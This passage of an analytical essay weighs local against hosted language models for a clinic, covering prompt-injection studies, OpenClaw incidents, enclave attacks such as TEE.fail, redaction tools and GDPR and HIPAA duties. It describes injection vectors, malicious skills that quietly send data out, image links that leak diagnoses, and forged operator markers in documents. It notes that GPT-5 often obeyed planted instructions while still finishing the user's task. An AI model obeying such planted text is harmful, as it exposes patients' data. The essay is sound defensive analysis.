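*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a simple divide between hosted and open models. The researchers gave 19 models long command-line tasks, ran the seven open ones on a local server, and recorded 26,220 attacks without added defences. Excluding Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose runs were cut short by a cost limit, the hosted models followed the attacker's instructions in 20.7% of attacks on average, and the open models in 20.2%. Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, followed them less often (10.4%)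 than the hosted GPT-5 (26.3%).

However, a model can score low because it is incompetent. GPT-3.5-Turbo followed the planted instructions in a below-average 16.8% of attacks, but it completed only 17.5% of its tasks even when nobody attacked it, and a model that fails at most of the user's tasks may also fail at an attacker's. Incompetence doesn't reliably prevent attacks from succeeding, since Llama-3.2-3B completed just as few tasks and followed the planted instructions in 29.9% of attacks. GPT-5 was far more capable, but it often carried out the planted instructions as though they were part of the user's task. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

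Results from OpenClaw are also mixed. In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), the hosted GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than two open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, which Bonn's hospital uses. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) ran 205 test cases and found that attacks succeeded in more categories with the open-weight Kimi K2.5 than with GPT-5.4 mini.

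| Test | Open-weight models | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, replayed attacks | Qwen3 VL 235B 53% | Nova 1 Premier 51%, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% |
| Damianakis and Psounis, fixed attack | Qwen3.6-35B 10.4% | Claude Haiku 5.5 4.1% |
| Damianakis and Psounis, repeated attempts | Qwen3.6-35B 24–84% | Claude Haiku 5.5 5–6% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Three small models 84–90% | GPT-4o 56%, Claude Sonnet 5 11% |
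| Nguyen and colleagues | Seven models 10–30% | Eleven models 8–42% |
| *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* | Llama-4-Maverick 35%, DeepSeek-R1 31% | GPT-5.2 37% |

Hosting by itself therefore predicts little. But the models with the lowest attack success rates in most of these tests are recent Claude models, which can't be downloaded. A clinic that switches from one of them to a model that fits on its own server should expect to lose some resistance. Better instructions can recover part of the loss. On a set of especially effective attacks, Nguyen and colleagues cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% by explicitly telling models not to follow instructions they found in their material. About one in seven of those attacks still succeeded, so switching to a local model calls for tighter permissions, not the looser ones that the four-step argument supports.

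### OpenClaw's record and its own advice

Security researchers found problems with OpenClaw early, and Buterin quotes several of their reports. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer asked their OpenClaw agent to summarise some web pages, one of which contained instructions to download and run a script. Another group examined skills, the add-ons that let an agent do new tasks, and found malicious instructions in roughly 15% of them. One skill made the agent send data to the skill author's server without the user noticing.

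Since then, *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, 2026) has covered findings by the security company Varonis. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly removed somebody from a waiting list. Hosted products have had similar trouble. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, within ten days in July.

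Better models prevent only some of these attacks. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested OpenClaw with four hosted models. Malicious instructions written as text in a skill succeeded 75% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.3% with Opus 4.6. When the skill contained a program, the attack succeeded at least 77% of the time with every model. A clinic should therefore decide which skills staff may install, whichever model it uses.

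One public trial went much better. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes inviting strangers to email an OpenClaw assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. The assistant received more than 6,000 emails from over 2,000 people and never leaked the secret. This is encouraging, but the assistant ran on Opus 4.6, had been told not to reply, and noted in its memory after about 500 emails that it seemed to be in a security exercise. Irarrázaval suspects that smaller models would have done worse.

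OpenClaw's developers share that view. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* says of assistants that use tools or read untrusted content, "Do not run those workloads on weak model tiers." The local-model guide recommends about $30,000 of hardware and warns that small or heavily compressed models are easier to hijack. It adds that local models skip the filters that hosted providers apply. For people who use a small model anyway, OpenClaw recommends:

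- tools that can read but not change anything
- a sandbox with access to very few files
- short lists of permitted actions
- no web search or browsing, unless the owner tightly controls what goes in

It considers small models usually fine for plain chat with trusted input and no tools. Some risk remains even with these precautions. NVIDIA, whose OpenClaw installation guide also covers local models, rates the risk "Medium to High".

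One injection risk does depend on who runs the model. Models use special markers to separate the operator's instructions from the user's text. Some self-hosted servers treat those markers as genuine even when they appear inside a document, so a letter could contain forged operator instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic filter the markers out of requests, and OpenClaw strips the common ones from outside content. If the clinic's contractor builds an application from scratch, it has to remove them too.

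### An assistant with no way out

A defender of the four-step argument can accept all of this and propose cutting the connections. An assistant that only summarises letters needs no search, email or hosted fallback. The clinic can set its firewall to block every outbound connection from the model's server, as Bonn did. The prompt then reaches no outside company, so the second premise is true. As with an air gap, hidden instructions could still spoil a summary, but they couldn't make the assistant send the letters out. A hosted model can't meet this condition because the clinic must keep at least its connection to the provider open.

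This is a good reply. A clinic that owns the hardware can isolate it, which is a benefit of local inference that buyers may miss, but the clinic gets that benefit only if somebody sets up the firewall. To check it, the clinic could unplug its internet line and see whether the assistant still works, then look through the firewall's records for connections the server attempted. The second check matters because telemetry usually fails without any visible sign.

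The isolation also has to cover the program that displays the model's output. Suppose hidden text makes the model end its summary with an image link whose web address contains the patient's diagnosis. The isolated server sends nothing to the attacker, but the secretary reads the summary in a browser on an ordinary office computer. If the page loads images, the browser requests this one and sends the diagnosis to the attacker. Showing summaries as plain text, without images or clickable links, prevents this.

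### Buterin's arrangement

Complete isolation doesn't suit people who want an assistant to read and answer their mail. Buterin's post does not contain the sentence "running the model locally means the data never leaves your machine", though *Security for Legal SaaS* attributes that argument to him. If he believed it, he would have had no reason to build most of what he built.

Buterin runs Qwen3.5:35B, an earlier version of the model in the *AutoPI* tests, on a laptop with a powerful graphics processor, where the model produces about 90 tokens a second. He starts most of his AI programs inside a sandbox, where they can access only the files in one folder and any others he has listed, and he controls which network ports they can use. The assistant can reach his email and Signal, a private messaging app, only through a small separate program, which lets it read messages and write to Buterin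 himself. If it tries to write to anyone else, a window shows him the message and waits for his approval.

The approval step doesn't depend on the model noticing an attack. When Buterin asked the model for a scam email as a test, it refused the first time but only warned him the second time. He describes the human and the model as two factors that must both agree, and hopes they make different mistakes. For a cryptocurrency wallet, he would let the assistant spend up to $100 a day without asking, but would limit the data attached to each payment because it could carry private information out.

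Buterin's assistant could still leak private data through web searches, because the approval window covers only messages. If the same process reads his mail and can reach the internet, an instruction hidden in an email could make it put private text into a search query without asking for his approval. As a possible extension, Buterin suggests a remedy in which only processes without internet access can see his messages. He also warns readers not to copy the setup and assume that it is secure.

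The clinic could borrow the approval step if staff have time to read what they approve. If one letter in ten led to an outgoing email and each check took 15 seconds (both numbers are invented), the secretary would spend ten minutes a day on 40 approvals. If every letter led to an email, she would spend 100 minutes a day and would probably start clicking without reading. A fixed list of regular correspondents would remove most of these checks, so she would only have to approve emails to new addresses, such as the fake laboratory's.

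## Remote processing that the operator cannot read

A clinic whose own server is too small to run a good model may have to send some of its letters to a hosted one. The first premise of the four-step argument depends on the common assumption that whoever runs the remote machine can read the text, which is correct for ordinary hosted inference. But Apple, Google and Meta now run some of their assistants' features on servers designed to prevent their own administrators from reading prompts.

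These servers use confidential computing, which sets aside part of the machine as a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave. The rest of the machine can't read the enclave's memory. Remote attestation lets a user check the software inside the enclave from another machine.

### One letter in an enclave

Suppose the clinic in Lyon rents a protected server, and a program on the secretary's computer sends it a letter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the hardware for such a server.

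1. The main processor creates a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and encrypts its memory. The host's operating system and its hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several customers, never have the key.
2. The graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the model's arithmetic, starts in a matching protected mode. The connection between the two processors is also encrypted.
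3. The hardware measures the software by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of the code loaded at launch. Changing a single line of that code changes the fingerprint.
4. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint. Its signing key has a certificate that leads back to the manufacturer. The GPU supplies a report of its own.
5. The secretary's program checks that the signatures are genuine, that the fingerprint matches software the clinic has accepted, that the chip has its security fixes, and that the report is new rather than a recording of an old one.
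6. If everything matches, the program encrypts the letter and releases the key in a form that only the checked server can use. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing.
7. The server decrypts the letter inside the enclave, runs the model, returns an encrypted summary and erases the text.

The last step depends on the software. An enclave would protect a program whether it saved the letters or deleted them, and the signed report would be valid either way. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, notes that attestation proves what code was loaded but not that the code is correct. The fingerprint is therefore useful to the clinic only if someone the clinic trusts has read the code and confirmed that it deletes the letters.

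### Who the clinic still has to trust

The clinic no longer has to trust the host's administrators, hypervisor, network or disks, but it still has to trust the companies that made the processor and the GPU, because they design the protection and vouch for the keys that sign the reports. It also has to trust the people who wrote and inspected the software.

AMD's designers assumed that the company housing the machine may attack it through the hypervisor but won't tamper with the chips or the memory. According to the primer, the same company usually runs the hypervisor and looks after the hardware. The clinic would therefore be protected from the company's software but would still rely on its technicians not to tamper with the hardware.

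If one firm makes the chip, writes the software and runs the data centre, a customer has nobody independent to rely on. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group, explains that the builder of the inference hardware can always add a hidden way to copy data out. No report signed by that hardware would reveal it.

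### What outsiders can check in each system

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing | OpenPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the device | Gemini features that handle sensitive phone data | AI features in WhatsApp | Any model a host offers |
| Inference hardware | Apple's chips, or NVIDIA GPUs on Google Cloud | Google's TPUs | NVIDIA GPUs | Depends on the host |
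| What outsiders can inspect | Published software, a public log and a copy of a server to test | A public record of server software | Audit reports and a log that Cloudflare keeps | The full source code |
| Outside examination | Researchers paid for finding flaws, and an accounting firm's report on controls | NCC Group | NCC Group and Trail of Bits | None cited at launch |

Of the three large companies' systems, Apple's, introduced in 2024, is the one outsiders can inspect most fully. According to Apple's explanation, reposted on ComputerBase, an Apple device releases the key to a request only to servers whose measured software matches a release in a public log. To run a version that copied prompts, Apple would have to publish that version in the log or fool the attestation. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* describes the virtual laboratory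 and security guide that Apple released for researchers to test its claims.

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which use NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple devices will still accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the system. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, attestation must rest on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest or careless chip maker should not be enough to expose that data. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Google's Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add that the two companies built the host software as open source so others could inspect it.

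Not all of the protections were in place at the start, and Apple planned to phase them in during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the companies hadn't disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved. A hospital could therefore have good evidence about what software would handle a prompt without knowing which country it would run in. European law on data transfers still depends on the country.

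Google's system required more trust in Google when it launched in November 2025. According to Anderson and colleagues, the phone checked that the server could use a key in Google's internal key store, rather than checking the enclave's signed report directly. The key store allowed this only after another internal system, Borg Prime, had verified the report. The reviewers found strong protection against a rogue administrator, but concluded that Google could still expose the data if it decided to "as a whole organization", for instance by having Borg Prime approve a server that copied prompts elsewhere.

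They call this power unavoidable because Google makes the inference chips. They are right, but public checks can make some abuses of it visible, and Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) offered few such checks beyond a ledger of software fingerprints. The company promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company published an updated technical brief, a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Devices will be able to verify the software before sending anything.

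The same announcement, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), describes a plan to store an assistant's memory on Google's servers, encrypted with keys that exist only on the user's devices. Previously, the system erased everything when a task ended. A thief who copied the stored memory would be unable to read it. But the enclave has to decrypt the memory each time the assistant uses it, so a flaw in the enclave could expose months of context instead of one request.

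Meta built Private Processing because ordinary AI features would have undone WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption, which prevents Meta's servers from reading messages. Meta (2025) required that any attempt to weaken the confidentiality guarantee either stop the system or become publicly discoverable. Two outside companies help with this. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on the message summariser, Cloudflare keeps the log of approved software, and Fastly relays requests in a way that hides who sent them. Hiding the sender makes it harder for a dishonest insider to pick out one person's requests. In May 2026 Meta began using the system for a whole chatbot mode (Reuters, *Meta introduces ‘Incognito Chat’ on WhatsApp for private AI conversations*, 2026).

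None of these three would summarise the Lyon clinic's 400 letters a day, because the companies built them for features of their own products. OpenPCC is a published standard that any host can adopt. *Introducing OpenPCC* (Mortensen, 2025) presents it on behalf of Confident Security, which sells a service based on it. The design hides prompts from the host and also hides who sent them, including clues from payments and the timing of requests. Anyone can read and run the code. Mortensen dismisses self-hosting as too expensive and redaction as prone to leaks. These complaints are fair, but they also help Confident Security sell its service.

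The clinic's software firm could also rent a protected machine and run an open-weight model on it. InfoQ reports that Google offered a cheaper type of confidential GPU server in preview, with the certificate company DigiCert checking attestations independently of Google. The clinic should ask where the firm checks the attestation, because if the firm's application server receives each letter, verifies the enclave and then forwards the text, the software firm can still read the letters even though the hosting company can't.

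### Flaws that auditors and researchers found

A compromised server can still produce a valid signed report if the measurement leaves something out. Before Meta launched Private Processing, the security company Trail of Bits examined it and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded some configuration files after the hardware had taken the measurement. A malicious employee could have used one to make the server run extra code that logged every message. The measurement would still have matched, so users' phones would have accepted the server.

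Two other flaws affected the phone's check. The phone accepted whatever security-patch level the server's firmware reported, so a server with old, vulnerable firmware could pass as an updated one. The signed report also contained nothing tied to the current connection, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere and shown the old report to new users indefinitely. Meta now includes a random value from the user's side in each report, so an old one no longer works.

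Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems before launch, partly fixed four, and explained why it left the other eight, all minor, unfixed. heise online's *Writing Help* reports another 21 findings from NCC Group's separate audit. These are large numbers for a system whose whole purpose is privacy, but Meta invited the auditors and published their findings, a list that customers of an ordinary hosted service seldom see.

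Apple's system had a similar gap. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry, describes a flaw in the program that prepares each server at startup, before the normal protections are running. Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, used it to write files with full administrator rights and to redirect the server's telemetry, including data about inference, to his own machine. The attack required control over the configuration that the server loaded, which an ordinary internet user wouldn't have. Amir's *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026) reports the payment Apple made to him.

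Selmanaj found the flaw using Apple's own virtual laboratory, which is good evidence that publishing the software helps. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), examined by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, offers a different kind of assurance. It covers the company's controls over the provisioning of these servers from May 2025 to April 2026. The flaw Selmanaj found was in the provisioning code. Examiners check whether a company's controls meet set criteria, so a hospital shouldn't treat their report as a search for bugs.

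The Google review was more technical but also had limits. Its ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it but did not examine the AMD-based enclave platform or the phone apps. To test whether a crash would save users' data, they had to watch Google staff demonstrate it over a shared screen. They also found that the system didn't disguise the length of encrypted prompts and answers, so an enclave alone does not protect against the kind of traffic analysis that Whisper Leak used.

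### Attacks on the memory

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on the hardware. It uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system's kernel. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes.

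The weakness comes from how the processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that, as long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and the researchers used such patterns to work out secret keys. Battering RAM, another attack disclosed that autumn, exploits the same property by making several addresses point to one place in memory. SecurityWeek notes that Battering RAM and the related WireTap worked only on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail also works on the DDR5 machines that run the newest Intel and AMD enclaves.

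The most valuable keys it exposed were those that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can produce a valid report for a machine that has no protection. The secretary's program would accept the signature as genuine and send the letter. The attack also affects protected GPUs, even though the interposer never touches them. *C8s* (2026) explains that the main processor is the "trust anchor" for the GPU's attestation. The TEE.fail team used stolen keys to run AI workloads outside the enclave while appearing to be inside it.

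Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither planned to issue mitigations. A software update wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because a circuit inside the processor does the encryption, and changing it means changing the hardware. The companies' position is also consistent with the design, which they never promised would resist someone with access to the memory slots.

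An attacker could in principle buy a server, extract its signing key at home and forge a report that makes the machine appear to be part of a trusted service. Providers can block this by accepting only particular machines. Apple does so with a hardware ledger, Meta added controls on which processors its system would trust, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse their own machines. These restrictions help against outsiders but not against a dishonest operator of an accepted machine.

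*TEE Anchor* observes that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better than other places, but the guards work for the operator. An enclave would still stop most of the people the Lyon clinic worries about, such as a curious administrator or an intruder like those Dragos detected, because they have no chance to install a device in the server.

A defence ministry may have to assume that a foreign state can compel the operator. Current enclaves make spying through the operator slower and riskier but can't rule it out, because the operator has the physical access and control of the host that TEE.fail requires. Confidential computing could still protect the ministry from the operator's individual employees.

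### Misuse that the provider can't see

Enclaves also hinder the misuse monitoring for which Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule. Meta promises that "no one, not even Meta, can read your conversations" in Incognito Chat, and eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can then scrutinise what the AI tells people. A filter inside the enclave can check answers before they leave, and Google's system has one. But the system erased each task's data when the task ended, so the filter couldn't have linked one request to another.

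One possible solution is to attest the monitoring software too, so that customers of schemes such as Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could verify what it reads and reports. In his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI's Tetali argues that attestation and similar techniques can support safety checks without routine human access. He also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. An appeal is hard to decide if nobody at the company may see the conversation, and somebody has to review a new fingerprint for each update.

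### Removing details before the text leaves

A clinic can also limit the personal details it sends. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small open-weight model that marks such details in a text so that software can replace them with labels such as "private person". It can run on a laptop or in a web browser, so the clinic can remove names before a letter reaches an application server.

Shapiro reports in *OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Processing* that, in OpenAI's own test on a public benchmark, the filter found 98.04% of the personal details, and 94.04% of what it marked was personal. If each of the clinic's letters contains ten such details and the filter misses them independently, the chance that a letter leaks at least one is 1 − 0.9804^10, or about 18%. That would be roughly 72 of the 400 letters each day. If the misses cluster in a few difficult letters, fewer letters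 would leak details, but each would reveal more.

The filter would probably do worse on French medical letters than on the benchmark. According to its documentation, results can be weaker on non-English text, unusual names and specialised fields. In another of OpenAI's tests, the filter's combined score for finding details and avoiding false alarms (F1) was 54% on an unfamiliar type of text, and rose to 96% after a little extra training. The clinic would need a few hundred letters marked up by hand to train the filter and measure how often it fails.

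The filter also covers only eight kinds of information, such as names, addresses, dates and account numbers. A diagnosis isn't among them, so the hosted model would still receive the course of a rare disease, which can identify a patient. If the filter replaces every date with the same label, the model can't work out that a fever began four days after an operation, which a summary may need to say. Software on the clinic's computer could instead shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, then restore the real ones when the summary came back.

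### Splitting the work between two models

In *PAPILLON* (2024), Li Siyan and colleagues had a local model rewrite each user's request without its private details and send the new version to a stronger hosted model. The local model then used the hosted answer and the original request to write the reply. On real chatbot requests, the best version of the system kept answer quality high in 85.5% of cases but still leaked 7.5% of the private information.

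Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the task. If a doctor asks whether a drug is safe for a pregnant patient with kidney disease, the hosted model can answer without the patient's name, town or employer, so the local model can put the question in general terms. Summarising a letter is different because the private history is the material to summarise. A local model capable enough to decide what to remove from the letter can probably write an acceptable summary itself.

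*Minions* (2025), by Avanika Narayan and colleagues at Stanford University, divides the work differently. The hosted model sends small tasks to the local model, which reads a long document and returns results for the hosted model to assemble. On financial, medical and scientific documents, this method achieved 97.9% of the hosted model's accuracy at less than a fifth of the cost. A simpler version, in which the two models only exchanged chat messages, saved far more money but reached only 87%. The team aimed to cut costs and did not measure leakage. The full document stays on the user's machine, but the local model's replies to the hosted model can repeat anything in it.

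Some designs split the model, running its first layers on the user's device and sending the resulting numbers to a server. Software can turn embeddings back into text, so a clinic should ask for evidence that nobody can recover text from these numbers.

### Computing on encrypted text

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the operator or the chip maker with the text. It lets a server compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer without having the key. An interposer on the memory would record only data that the server itself couldn't read.

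The obstacle is speed. In *THOR* (2024), Jungho Moon and colleagues took about ten minutes on a single data-centre GPU to process one short encrypted passage with BERT, a model with roughly 110 million parameters. At that rate, the clinic's 400 letters a day would take about 67 hours of computing, and BERT can't write summaries. Useful assistants have billions of parameters and repeat the calculation for every token they produce. Anderson and colleagues judged in late 2025 that the best known methods were still "many orders of magnitude" too slow for AI inference.

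They reached the same conclusion about multi-party computation, in which several companies each process a disguised share of the data and could read it only by combining their shares. Even if it were fast enough, the clinic would need several hosts that it trusted not to do this.

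## Duties and internal rules that apply wherever the model runs

Even if no outside company could read a clinic's letters, a staff member who read the summaries might use them against the people described. The third premise of the four-step argument, that no remaining risk justifies the controls, has to hold for the risk to those people too.

### A manager and a folder of medical notes

Suppose the practice manager at the clinic in Lyon keeps a folder of health information that staff gave her so that she could arrange sick leave and lighter duties. It includes a nurse's depression and a receptionist's fertility treatment. Before deciding whose contracts to renew, the manager has the local model read the folder and rank the staff by how much work they will probably miss next year. Most people would say she had wronged the nurse and the receptionist, even though the server has no internet connection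 and no vendor receives any of the data.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) explains why in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, which addresses public surveillance, such as street cameras, a problem that older theories of privacy handled badly. She argues that every social setting has norms about what information is appropriate there and how it may be passed on, and that breaking those norms violates privacy. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a medical setting, where people expect to discuss their physical condition but not their salary. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* adds that many patients wouldn't mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold the records to a marketing company.

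Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, describes each flow of information by its actors, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes (the "transmission principle"). *Privacy Conductor* (2026) counts the three actors separately, giving five parameters that must all fit the norms.

| Parameter | The nurse tells the manager | The manager ranks the staff |
|---|---|---|
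| Subject | The nurse | The nurse |
| Sender | The nurse | The manager, from her folder |
| Recipient | The manager, as the person who plans the shifts | The manager, as the person who decides on contracts |
| Type of information | A depression | A forecast of absences based on the depression |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to get lighter duties | Without the nurse's knowledge |

The same woman receives the information both times, but in a different role. Moving the model to Virginia would add the provider as a recipient and leave the other entries unchanged. Running the model locally therefore prevents one possible breach of the norms, but not this one. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about physical places, which she thinks shape privacy more through their social function, such as being a home or a hospital, than through their location.

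The model makes such a wrong more likely because it can read years of notes in a few minutes. The manager could have read the folder herself, but that might have taken her days.

A more serious objection is that the theory seems to condemn anything new, since the clinic's patients never expected a language model to summarise their letters either. Nissenbaum doesn't treat a new flow as wrong in itself. She compares it with the old one by its effects on the people concerned, then by general values such as fairness, and then by the purposes of the setting. A summary that helps a patient's own doctor serves the purpose of medicine. The ranking does badly on all of these, because staff who hear about it will hide their illnesses or put off treatment, and an ill nurse who hides it may endanger patients. A harder case would be searching old letters for patients who might want to join a drug trial.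 Reasonable people would disagree about the norm there, and the theory wouldn't settle the disagreement.

Many products still rely on where the model runs to protect privacy. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, examined 11 tools that promise to keep prompts private. Close to half relied on running the model locally, and none was designed for a particular setting such as medicine. The team criticises this use of the same protections in every setting, but its definition of a trusted environment can include all the infrastructure that a company controls, so the manager falls outside the problem it studies. That limit is reasonable in research on outside providers, but a buyer who took the paper for a full account of privacy would overlook the manager.

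The model might not refuse to rank the staff. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) found that models' internal representations encode privacy norms with near-perfect accuracy, yet the models violated those norms in up to 42% of test scenarios. *Privacy Conductor* argues for enforcing such limits outside the model. In Lyon, that means the application can't open the folder of staff notes, whatever the manager types.

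### GDPR duties with and without a vendor

The GDPR leads to much the same conclusion. It requires organisations to collect personal data for a stated purpose and use it only in compatible ways. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) connects this rule to the context in which people gave their data and to their reasonable expectations. Fetching old data for a new task counts as a use, so the new purpose must also be compatible, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Choosing whom to let go is hard to reconcile with the original purpose of arranging sick leave. The manager couldn't easily rely on consent either, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

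| Duty | Hosted model | Local model, no outside company involved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the original or a compatible purpose | Applies | Applies |
| Use no more data than the task needs | Applies | Applies |
| Have a legal ground, and an exception for health data | Applies | Applies |
| Keep the data secure | Shared with the provider | Rests on the clinic alone |
| Assess the impact of high-risk processing beforehand | Applies | Applies |
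| Let people see their data | Applies | Applies |
| Sign a contract with the processor | Applies | Falls away |
| Meet the rules on transfers abroad | Applies if data leaves the European Economic Area | Falls away |

Local AI Master's *GDPR-Compliant Local AI* (2026), from a site that promotes self-hosting, advertises the last two rows as benefits that a company gets "without writing a single contract". This is correct only if nobody else handles the data. A firm that rents out the server is a processor (someone who handles personal data on another's behalf), and so is a contractor who can read the letters while maintaining a machine in the basement. The company needs a contract with either one. If the contractor logs in from outside the European Economic Area, the transfer rules also apply.

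The impact assessment is a written analysis of the risks to people, which the organisation completes before it starts processing their data. European guidelines list nine warning signs, and two are usually enough to require an assessment. The letter summariser has at least two, health data and vulnerable people. So does the manager's ranking, since the guidelines count employees as vulnerable because of their employer's power over them. The manager would have had trouble justifying the ranking in writing. If the summariser runs locally, the clinic's assessment can leave out the provider but needs to cover the clinic's own security in more detail.

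The clinic must also "be able to demonstrate compliance" (Article 5, reproduced in Eduverse's *Principles relating to processing of personal data*). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, confirmed in February 2026 that the organisation deploying an agent remains legally responsible for what the agent does with personal data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that this settles who is liable, but not whether an action was authorised, proportionate or reversible. The clinic has to decide those things itself, for instance by choosing which actions need a person's approval.

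The nurse would most likely discover the ranking by using her right to request her data. That right may become weaker. EU governments agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position for amending the GDPR. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. But researchers at the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the Commission's original proposal would weaken employees' rights. *Digitaler Omnibus*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, warns that misuse of data at work could become harder to uncover.

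### Personal use at home

The GDPR does not normally apply to a woman who runs a model on her laptop to summarise letters about her father's illness. DPO Centre's *Recital 18* quotes the exemption for "a purely personal or household activity" with no connection to a profession or business. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption?* adds that the person must not make the data public.

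The exemption depends on what she is doing, so it would also cover her if she used ChatGPT. However, the GDPR still binds companies that supply the means for such personal processing, so OpenAI would have its own duties towards her father's data. If she runs a downloaded model on her own laptop, there may be no such company. This is the only situation in which running a model locally can leave nobody with GDPR duties, and her father would then rely entirely on her discretion.

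Courts read the exemption narrowly. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes a case in which the EU's highest court refused to apply it to a home camera that filmed the surroundings of the house to identify burglars. A family's records about its nanny aren't exempt either, according to Withers' *How commercial are your household activities*. If one of the Lyon doctors takes 20 letters home and summarises them on her own laptop, she is working. *AI-driven Personalized Privacy Assistants* (2025) notes that when an assistant on someone's own device isn't purely for private purposes, the employer may be the responsible party. The clinic could therefore be responsible for the doctor's use of the model, even if it has never seen the model.

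### HIPAA and the AI Act

In the United States, HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies to most health-care providers, insurers and their contractors. It requires a risk analysis, a separate login for each user, technical limits on access, and activity records that the organisation regularly reviews. For most purposes other than treatment, staff may use only the minimum necessary information. These duties also apply when the model runs on a server in the organisation's own building. If there is no vendor, the main requirement that no longer applies is the business associate agreement, HIPAA's counterpart to the GDPR's processor contract.

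American regulators act even when no vendor is involved. In 2023 Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State agreed to pay $240,000 after an investigation into 23 security guards who had used their own logins to look through the records of 419 people without a work reason. But HIPAA wouldn't cover the manager's folder, because it excludes employment records that a hospital holds as an employer. An American nurse would have to rely on employment and disability law.

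Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a system the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs "under their control". Running the model locally can therefore make the duty heavier, because a clinic that runs the system itself controls all the logs, while one that uses a hosted system may control few of them.

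The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and decisions about employees, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

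The letter summariser probably isn't high-risk unless it counts as a medical device. The manager's ranking could well be high-risk, since it informs decisions about contracts. The clinic would then also have to tell its staff before using it, and by using a general assistant for that purpose, it might take on the heavier duties of a system's provider. Intending to comply won't be enough. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that those policies cover their AI systems.

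### Watching one's own users

Hosted providers monitor traffic for hacking, fraud and stolen keys. They cannot tell that a receptionist is reading about her neighbour, so an organisation has to detect this kind of misuse itself wherever the model runs. If it runs the model locally, it also has to monitor for hacking, fraud and stolen keys.

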